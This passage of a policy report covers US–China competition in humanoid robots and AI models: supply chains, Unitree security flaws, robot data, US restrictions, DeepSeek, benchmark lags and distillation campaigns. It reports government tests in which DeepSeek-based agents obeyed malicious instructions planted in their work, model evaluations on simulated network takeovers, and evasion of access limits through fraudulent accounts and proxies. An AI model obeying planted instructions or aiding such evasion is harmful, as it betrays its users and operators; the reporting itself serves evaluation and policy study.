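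Smart Analytics says that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics also add up to 70%. The two firms may be describing the same market in different categories, with Smart Analytics counting entertainment such as theme parks as commercial.

Sales figures don't show whether a robot works by itself. A humanoid that dances on stage keeps its own balance, but it usually follows a routine that engineers prepared. Organisers of Beijing's robot half marathon in April 2026 said about 40% of the machines navigated on their own, while people steered the others by remote control. *From the stage to the shop floor* (Global Times, 2026) reports that an exhibitor at the World Robot Conference in August showed more than 30 live feeds of robots working as traffic police, patrol guards and car sales staff.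 The feeds alone can't show whether people were controlling the robots remotely.

The best-documented work that robots do on their own is simple and repetitive. Figure says that its robots spent much of 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Vedomosti reports that a joint project in China between the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from trials to daily use in pharmacies. A UBTech executive told the Financial Times that the company's factory humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only on certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. This is unusually good evidence because he had an incentive to give a higher figure. Counterpoint describes most factory and warehouse projects as experimental, though it expects faster growth in the first half of 2027.

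### Who makes the parts

The US and Chinese humanoid robot industries depend on each other. China's makers rely on Nvidia's chips and software, but are quickly finding Chinese suppliers for the hardware, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. American makers get their chips from US companies and buy much of the rest in Asia.

- **Motors** need strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes more than 90% of these.
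- **Gears** that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, precise movement were long a Japanese speciality. Chinese companies such as Leaderdrive now sell cheaper ones.
- **Sensors** come from more countries. Chinese companies lead in lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while American, European and Japanese companies are strong in cameras and force sensors.
- **Batteries** are mostly Chinese too, since China makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells.

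Magnets are the clearest vulnerability. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for some rare earths and magnets, and Elon Musk said soon afterwards that the rule had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts for such a robot cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

The evidence on industrial robots is less specific to China. After a year-long investigation, the Commerce Department found that the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, makes less than it consumes and underuses its factories, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). But Japanese and European companies such as Fanuc, Yaskawa and ABB make many of the robots in American factories. The finding covers imports in general, so it does not distinguish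 dependence on Japan for welding arms from dependence on China for magnets, which is a different problem.

### The flaws in Unitree's robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale in the United States, has warned that foreign robots collect data that hostile governments could use to watch Americans. It also fears that someone could take control of the robots remotely. The best public evidence for both concerns comes from independent researchers who took apart Unitree's products.

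In early 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1, a robot dog popular with universities. Anyone with the right key could look through a connected robot's cameras and steer it. That September they disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several newer models, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, found that a G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every few minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree said it had fixed most of the flaws.

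These findings justify keeping such robots out of military bases and power stations, but they do not show that the Chinese government has used the robots to spy. The Bluetooth flaw looks more like the careless engineering common in cheap connected devices than the work of a spy agency, since anyone nearby could exploit it. Beijing could still use the robots to spy without such a flaw, because it can order a Chinese company to cooperate with its intelligence services and the maker controls the software updates.

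### Armed robots in PLA exercises

Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. The machine entered a building ahead of the soldiers. It looked like a commercial Unitree model, though Unitree says it does not sell to the military. Later broadcasts showed heavier four-legged machines, which the PLA calls robot wolves, in army drills that included a practice beach landing. Some of them appeared in Beijing's military parade in September 2025.

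The PLA is plainly testing ground robots. The footage is weak evidence of how well they would fight, because the army chose what to film and the defenders were not trying to jam the controls. All of these machines have four legs. The military case for humanoids is much weaker. In July 2025, an article in the PLA's newspaper warned that humanoids could kill indiscriminately and called for research into the ethics and law of using them.

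American forces have run similar tests. In 2023 US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that, according to the defence news site The War Zone, appeared to be a Unitree Go1. Any army can buy cheap commercial robots. An American import ban would stop the Marines from using Chinese ones and reduce Chinese makers' revenue somewhat, but it would not affect the PLA.

### Does factory data make better robots?

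The concern about data has most to do with AI. The USCC's staff set it out in August 2026 in the USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). Their argument has four steps:

1. AI developers have used up most of the text on the open web, so it no longer gives anyone an edge.
2. The scarce data is now inside companies and machines, where nobody can scrape it.
3. China has the world's largest manufacturing base, and its robots record what they do.
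4. Its government is building exchanges, accounting rules and standards so that companies can sell this data to one another, which could improve robots across the whole economy.

USCC's earlier staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) suggested that such data "may compound into advantages" that American models could not easily copy.

China's two million industrial robots provide much less useful training data than one might expect from their number. A modern robot model takes in camera images and an instruction and predicts the next movement. It learns from examples that pair a robot's camera images with the action that the robot or its operator took next. An ordinary welding arm produces few useful examples, because it follows the same path thousands of times a day and often has no camera.

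Robots cope better with unfamiliar settings when their training data covers more places and objects, according to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University. Lin's team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks and found that further demonstrations in the same setting soon made little difference. Factories are designed to keep everything the same, so they don't provide the variety these models need.

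Pooling varied data helps. In 2023 Google DeepMind and more than 30 laboratories combined records from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment project. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the combined records succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own models. Chinese companies could plausibly gain a great deal by pooling recordings from thousands of robots that sort, pack and assemble different things, but the USCC's staff offer no measurement of such a gain from factory data.

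Chinese companies share little of their internal data because they regard it as a competitive advantage and, since the crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020, do not much trust state-run exchanges. Datasets on local exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality. China's data market is worth more than 200 billion yuan a year, but even the largest exchanges handle only a few billion each. In June 2026 regulators stopped approving new data-backed securities because local governments were using them to get around debt limits.

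The staff do document deliberate data collection. They point to the state-funded centres where people train robots and to an exchange for embodied AI data that the online retailer JD has launched. According to the consultancy APCO, the government also began a programme in 2026 to put more than 10,000 humanoids and similar robots to routine use in over 100 kinds of task. Such varied work should produce much better training data than welding does.

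American companies can also collect data deliberately. The startup Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, and that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would gather about 520,000 hours a year, more than the 300,000 or so that AgiBot's Shanghai data factory could record. In the best-known case of a Chinese robot maker sharing its data, AgiBot put more than a million of its recordings online, where foreign rivals, including American ones, can download them.

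*The Robotics Data Gap* (An 2026) argues that the United States has to catch up in robot training data. Phillip An runs a company that builds infrastructure for such data and would benefit if Washington agreed. In remarks carried by the Chinese news site Guancha, the USCC's Michael Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The brief better supports a narrower proposal, which is to pay for varied robot data and make it available to American laboratories. China's advantage in robot data is real but lies mostly in the future, when it may have hundreds of thousands of robots doing varied work and its companies may have better reasons to share what they collect.

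### What Washington has done

In the 2024 report that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, the USCC also asked Congress to consider restricting or banning imports of advanced humanoids controlled by Chinese companies. The same recommendation covered energy equipment that suppliers can service remotely. Congress passed no such ban, but on 28 July 2026 the FCC blocked new foreign-made models of mobile robots and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. These categories closely match the USCC's, though this does not prove that the FCC acted on its advice.

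The FCC did this by adding the products to its Covered List, its register of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed products cannot get the authorisation they need for sale. The rule applies to humanoids and robot dogs made anywhere abroad, whoever owns the maker, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). A new humanoid built in Japan therefore needs an exemption, while a Chinese company might avoid the rule by building its robots in the United States. The Pentagon can approve exemptions and has done so in batches since September.

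Already approved models can stay on the market, and makers can send them certain software updates until at least January 2029. Researchers found the flaws in older Unitree models, so the rule may do least about the robots with the best-documented problems. Blocking updates would make those robots less safe, but allowing updates leaves open the route a hostile maker would most likely use.

The tariff investigation covered much more, including industrial arms, machine tools and ovens. The Commerce Department opened it in September 2025 under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted the finding that these imports threaten national security but imposed no tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026). He instead ordered talks with trading partners,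 and officials must report to him by about 26 April 2027. He can still impose tariffs or quotas after that.

Congress has focused on government purchases. In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the American Security Robotics Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other adversaries. A separate House bill would create a national commission on robotics. Neither appears to have become law.

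The United States also appears to have no national robotics strategy, although its automation industry has asked for one since 2025. IFR credits China's lead partly to the strategy Beijing adopted about ten years ago. The October proclamation does mention a possible programme to encourage investment in American robot production, but the programme has no budget so far. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) describes it as a possible step towards federal incentives.

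### The cost of doing without

Restrictions on imported robots can undermine the administration's goal of increasing domestic manufacturing, because factories in a high-wage country need robots to compete. A tariff on robot arms would raise the cost of a new American plant but not a Chinese one. Officials seem aware of this. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department partly exempted some industrial robots and parts from the steel and aluminium tariffs. The FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing particular automated vehicles in its American chip factories, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026).

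Avoiding Chinese suppliers makes humanoid robots more expensive, but this will matter less as the robots improve. On Morgan Stanley's estimates, the parts for a robot that works 20,000 hours before wearing out cost $2.30 an hour with Chinese suppliers and $6.55 without them. If the robot is only 40% as productive as a person, matching an hour of human work takes $5.75 or about $16.40 in parts, before maintenance, electricity and supervision. American factory workers earn nearly $30 an hour, which leaves plenty of room for those other costs if the parts are Chinese, but perhaps not if they aren't.

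The loss would affect researchers sooner. Unitree has sold a small humanoid for about $6,000, and American universities use its robots because few others are affordable. A laboratory that can buy only one robot instead of five would also collect less of the varied data that the USCC wants Americans to have.

The case for accepting these costs rests on what happened with drones. DJI, a Chinese company, sold good drones so cheaply that most American rivals left the consumer market. When the US government later decided that the drones were a security risk, police forces and farmers had few substitutes. Humanoids are at an earlier stage and have few American customers, so restrictions cause less disruption now than they would in ten years. This argument is strongest for mobile robots with cameras and network connections in sensitive places. It is much weaker for magnets and gears, which cannot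 collect data and which American robot makers need to build replacements for the Chinese machines.

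## DeepSeek and the measurement of the gap

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a laboratory funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight language model that came close to the best American systems in mathematics and coding. By the end of the month, R1 had convinced many Americans that China was catching up in AI.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier without publishing its method. DeepSeek did publish its method, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, credits with making training simpler. It works roughly like this:

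1. The model tries the same problem many times.
2. A fixed rule checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the right answer.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts that beat the group's average, and less likely to produce the others.

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so training reinforces the four above that average and discourages the 12 below it. Older methods used more computing power because they needed a second model to evaluate the first.

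On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, AI companies would buy fewer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said cheaper AI could be a good thing.

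The Sputnik comparison exaggerates what DeepSeek did, because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, whereas DeepSeek followed OpenAI. The investors were also wrong about chips, at least in the short run, since by July Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion, more than before the crash.

### What the $6 million paid for

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million was for V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then used as the base for R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its V3 technical report by pricing 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, which is equivalent to renting 2,048 chips for about 57 days.

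DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the price of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that training at about $294,000. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million.

DeepSeek therefore reported the figure honestly, but it was easy to misuse. American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on comparable training runs, so DeepSeek's was several times cheaper. Many commentators instead compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient.

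R1 was also weak evidence for the claim, made by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others, that export controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's slowed-down H800 chips, so its success exposed a loophole in the 2022 controls that Washington had already closed.

### Device bans and the AI Action Plan

Government bodies responded first by blocking DeepSeek's app. The US Navy warned its personnel not to use it before the market fell. NASA and the state of Texas banned it from official devices by the end of January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In December 2025, the annual defence act required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The app stores users' data in China, where the state can demand it, which is a good reason to keep it off government phones regardless of how capable the model is.

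The larger response was *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered an action plan on 23 January, four days before the crash, so the panic over DeepSeek did not cause it, though it may have influenced the contents. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It mentions China by name in only a few places, but competition with China and other rivals is its argument for measures of many kinds:

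- **Energy and data centres.** Agencies should issue permits faster, because China has expanded its electricity grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated.
- **State regulation.** Agencies should consider steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules.
- **Open models.** The government should encourage American open-weight models, since these could become the standard worldwide.
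- **Sales to allies.** American companies should sell friendly countries complete packages of chips, models and software, so that those countries don't turn to rivals.
- **Export controls.** Officials should explore location checks for advanced chips and restrict more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines.
- **Testing.** The Commerce Department should evaluate Chinese models, including for Communist Party propaganda.

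The export controls and the tests deal with China directly. The case against state regulation is much less direct, because it assumes that state laws slow American laboratories enough to matter. The plan does not estimate that effect. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave a reason for urgency that the plan lacked when he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

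### Epoch AI's lag in months

Sacks's figure is close to the best-known independent estimate. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the American research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. No model has been run on every benchmark, so Epoch uses a statistical method to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together.

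The lag is the time since an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. Using this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours gave a figure of six and a half months in late 2026.

Because companies release models at irregular intervals, the lag depends on how one defines it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can count from the frontier model that scored just below the Chinese one, from the one that scored just above it, or from a smooth line through the data. R1 scored about 139. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored about 137, so R1 was four months behind by the first method. The full o1, released in December, scored about 143, so R1 was only one month behind by the second. The smooth line gives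 a lag between these two, and scaling01 prefers it.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 159.4, which is as wide as the usual gap between the two countries. An average over many models is much more reliable than a comparison of any two.

### The American and British government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the tests that the Action Plan ordered. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on frontier American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American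 AI dominates". His department also promotes American AI abroad, which is a reason to look for evidence from outside the department.

Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's models. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93% to 92%, but trailed it on a set of real software repairs, 56% to 63%.

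By May 2026, when CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was also estimating a lag. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then scales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the leading American model in the test, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

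The overall score hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |

CAISI took good precautions by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and the measured lag would shrink if CAISI gave more weight to mathematics.

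CAISI's latest estimate of a Chinese model's overall lag is somewhat smaller, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026 by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. One of the networks requires 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks. Open models from January to September 2025 had been six to 10 months behind.

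AISI cautions that these results cover only hacking and that it tested few networks. It also compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, though this hardly matters here because both leading open models it reported on were Chinese.

### How 2.7% can mean about five months

Stanford's figure of 2.7% for the performance gap between American and Chinese models seems to contradict the evidence above. In April 2026 Stanford HAI wrote that the gap had "effectively closed", and Fortune (2026) reported that China had nearly closed it.

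The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese score. Under the usual chess formula, the American model would win about 56% of the votes between the two, excluding ties.

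Percentages mean little on such a scale because its zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same 39-point gap would become 8.4%, even though no votes had changed.

A better approach is to estimate how long the leaders took to gain 39 points. In February 2025 the top American model had 1,405 points. By March 2026 the top score had risen by 98 points, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, gaining 39 points takes about five months. The estimate is rough because it uses only two dates, but it makes Stanford's figure broadly consistent with the others.

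The same arithmetic works on Epoch's index, where the frontier rises 14 to 15 points a year:

- At 14 points a year, a lag of 6.5 months is 14 × 6.5 ÷ 12 = 7.6 points.
- At 15 points a year, it is 15 × 6.5 ÷ 12 = 8.1 points.

So the lag is about 8 points, or two-fifths of the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on this scale. The gap sounds smaller as a percentage, because 8 points is only 5% of Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.

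Arena also measures what people like in a short conversation, not whether a model can finish a long piece of work. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can improve their ranking by privately testing several versions of a model and by training on data from the site.

### Did the gap widen or narrow?

It did both. The table pairs each Chinese model with the American model it roughly matched, using Epoch's scores for 2025 and CAISI's for 2026.

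| Chinese model | Released | Roughly level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Between o1-mini and o1 (September and December 2024) | 1 to 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

R1 was unusually close to the frontier, and Chinese developers then lost ground. In July 2025 Alibaba's best model scored 145 on Epoch's index, about two points behind xAI's Grok 4. Strong Chinese models released over the next five months also scored about 145, while the best American score rose to 154. The gap also widened in Arena's ratings. R1 was five points behind the leader in February 2025, and the gap that Stanford described as closed was 39 points a year later.

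The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in Arena's test of web page design, and Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was still far behind the best American models at hacking. In a 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tests of attack-writing, while the best American models succeeded in about 20. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, though that is one of the abilities that worry governments most.

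By September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth place on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47, and that the lag might grow to nine months.

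Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, had found nearly the opposite in October. It put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The estimate used LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Even if these scores are correct, they are weak evidence of the size of a lead, because when both sides score above 80%, the stronger one has little room to score higher. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

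Artificial Analysis had switched to a new set of tests in September, so its 18-point gap isn't comparable with the much smaller ones it showed in the summer. The lag seems to have gone up and down since R1, mostly between four and nine months, without a lasting trend. Even a steady lag can mean a growing difference in ability when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by about 90% in April 2024. At the old speed, six and a half months of progress added about 4 points on Epoch's index, half of what it adds today.

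Qian notes that Americans kept describing China as catching up while repeated tests showed it behind, and suspects that many are still reacting to the shock of January 2025. The confusion also arises partly because each strong Chinese release does narrow the gap for a few weeks and gets far more coverage than the American release that widens it again.

### Why analysts differ

The choice of tests affects the measured gap the most. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. Zhipu likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

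Developers can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on the questions. American companies do this too, and critics accused Meta of it in 2025, which Meta disputed. Small changes in how a test is given can also affect scores. When CAISI gave models a short instruction from Zhipu on formatting answers to mathematics problems, scores rose by 5% to 10%, more than the gap on Arena.

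A Chinese model might score well for reasons other than tuning. Zhipu's fairly small GLM-5.3 matched leading American models on public tests in August. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) discussed whether the results were real and suggested the simplest explanation was that Zhipu is very good at its work. Another possible reason is distillation from American models.

Unreleased models push the estimates in the other direction. CAISI's comparison in May covered only publicly available models, so it left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which at first only selected partners could use. In July, CAISI included Mythos, which scored 57% on an attack-writing test, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. An American company can use such a model in its own research long before the public can use it. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, but outsiders don't know how good those models are.

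Buyers often care more about price than about having the most capable model. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. By May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. AISI estimated that one long run through its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for one attempt with Opus or 71 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if every attempt fails at the same step. Chinese companies are in a price war, so their prices may not cover their costs.

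Finally, some analysts compare open models with closed ones and describe the result as the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the usual rate of progress, an 8-point gain would take six or seven months. Both figures can be correct because the frontier advances in jumps. Just after a big American release, an open model can match the best model from four months earlier and still be far behind the new one.

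Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open models, estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half the time. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the figures Ahmed reported two months later don't suggest that they are catching up.

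Mozilla's four-month figure also assumes that users reach the models through an online service. The gap is much longer for a company that wants to run a model on its own modest hardware. Kimi K3 is free to download, but it takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

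## Distillation and Chinese open-weight models

Chinese laboratories' models are only months behind the best American ones, though they are built with far less computing power. Many officials in Washington think copying explains much of this, and they accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. They also warn that American companies are starting to depend on cheap open-weight models from Chinese laboratories.

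### What distillation can copy

A developer that wants to distil a closed model usually does four things:

1. It writes a large number of questions in areas where its own model is weak, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that does not run.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

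The student model learns methods that the teacher's developer found through long and expensive trial and error. DeepSeek showed this openly when it used R1 to teach a much smaller Qwen model from Alibaba. In DeepSeek's own tests, the Qwen model solved about 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. The same Qwen model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

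In distillation, the student model learns only from the teacher model's answers to the questions it is asked, and does not receive a copy of the teacher's parameters. The student needs broad knowledge of its own before it can make much use of those answers, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. A student that only imitates tends to be somewhat worse than its teacher, so a developer that wants to get ahead has to do new research.

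### The accusations

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had been banning accounts it suspected of distilling its models, and DeepSeek was one of the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs, Just Security reports. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

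On 16 April the select committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid their locations by sending requests through grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". By mid-2026, Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's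 *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the two American companies' logs. But Chan told the April hearing that Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, and the agencies have now backed the accusations, so large-scale distillation probably took place. The evidence of state involvement is weaker, since the agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

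Distillation is also common in the industry. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique but object to how Chinese companies evaded restrictions and broke the American companies' terms of use.

DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Beijing's replies have been more general. Asked in November 2026 about a plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, the Chinese embassy said politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

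### How much of China's progress it explains

The three agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Chan, who took the campaigns seriously, told the committee that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to innovations in Chinese papers that American researchers recognise. Chan, who is independent of the companies, did not estimate how much of that progress came from distillation, and the agencies' summary gives no figure for the time or money it saved.

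If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max model on 36 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 times as many. Distillation therefore cannot replace the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general knowledge. But later stages use much less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens can make a large difference there.

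According to Engadget, the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Fable came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so Moonshot had a few weeks to collect and use the data. That could be enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That cost could have been small, since 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. DeepSeek saved more by not having to do research that an American company had already paid for.

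### A fast follower

At the April hearing, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, called China a "fast-following adversary" whose "ambitions outstrip its abilities". He argued that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and chips force it to compete by illegitimate means.

This account fits badly with the fear that China will reach AGI first. A Chinese laboratory could distil an American AGI only after an American company had built it and let outsiders use it. The more Chinese progress depends on copying, the less reason there is to think China is close enough to win. Copying could still help China overtake the United States if its laboratories put the money and chips they saved into original research, but the Chinese models released so far have stayed behind American ones.

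The same evidence strengthens the case for guarding American models. If the United States built AGI first, distillation could help China build something similar sooner, perhaps cutting a six-month lead to three. Distillation requires querying the model, so the surest protection is to withhold it from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview, though a company that does this gives up most of the revenue.

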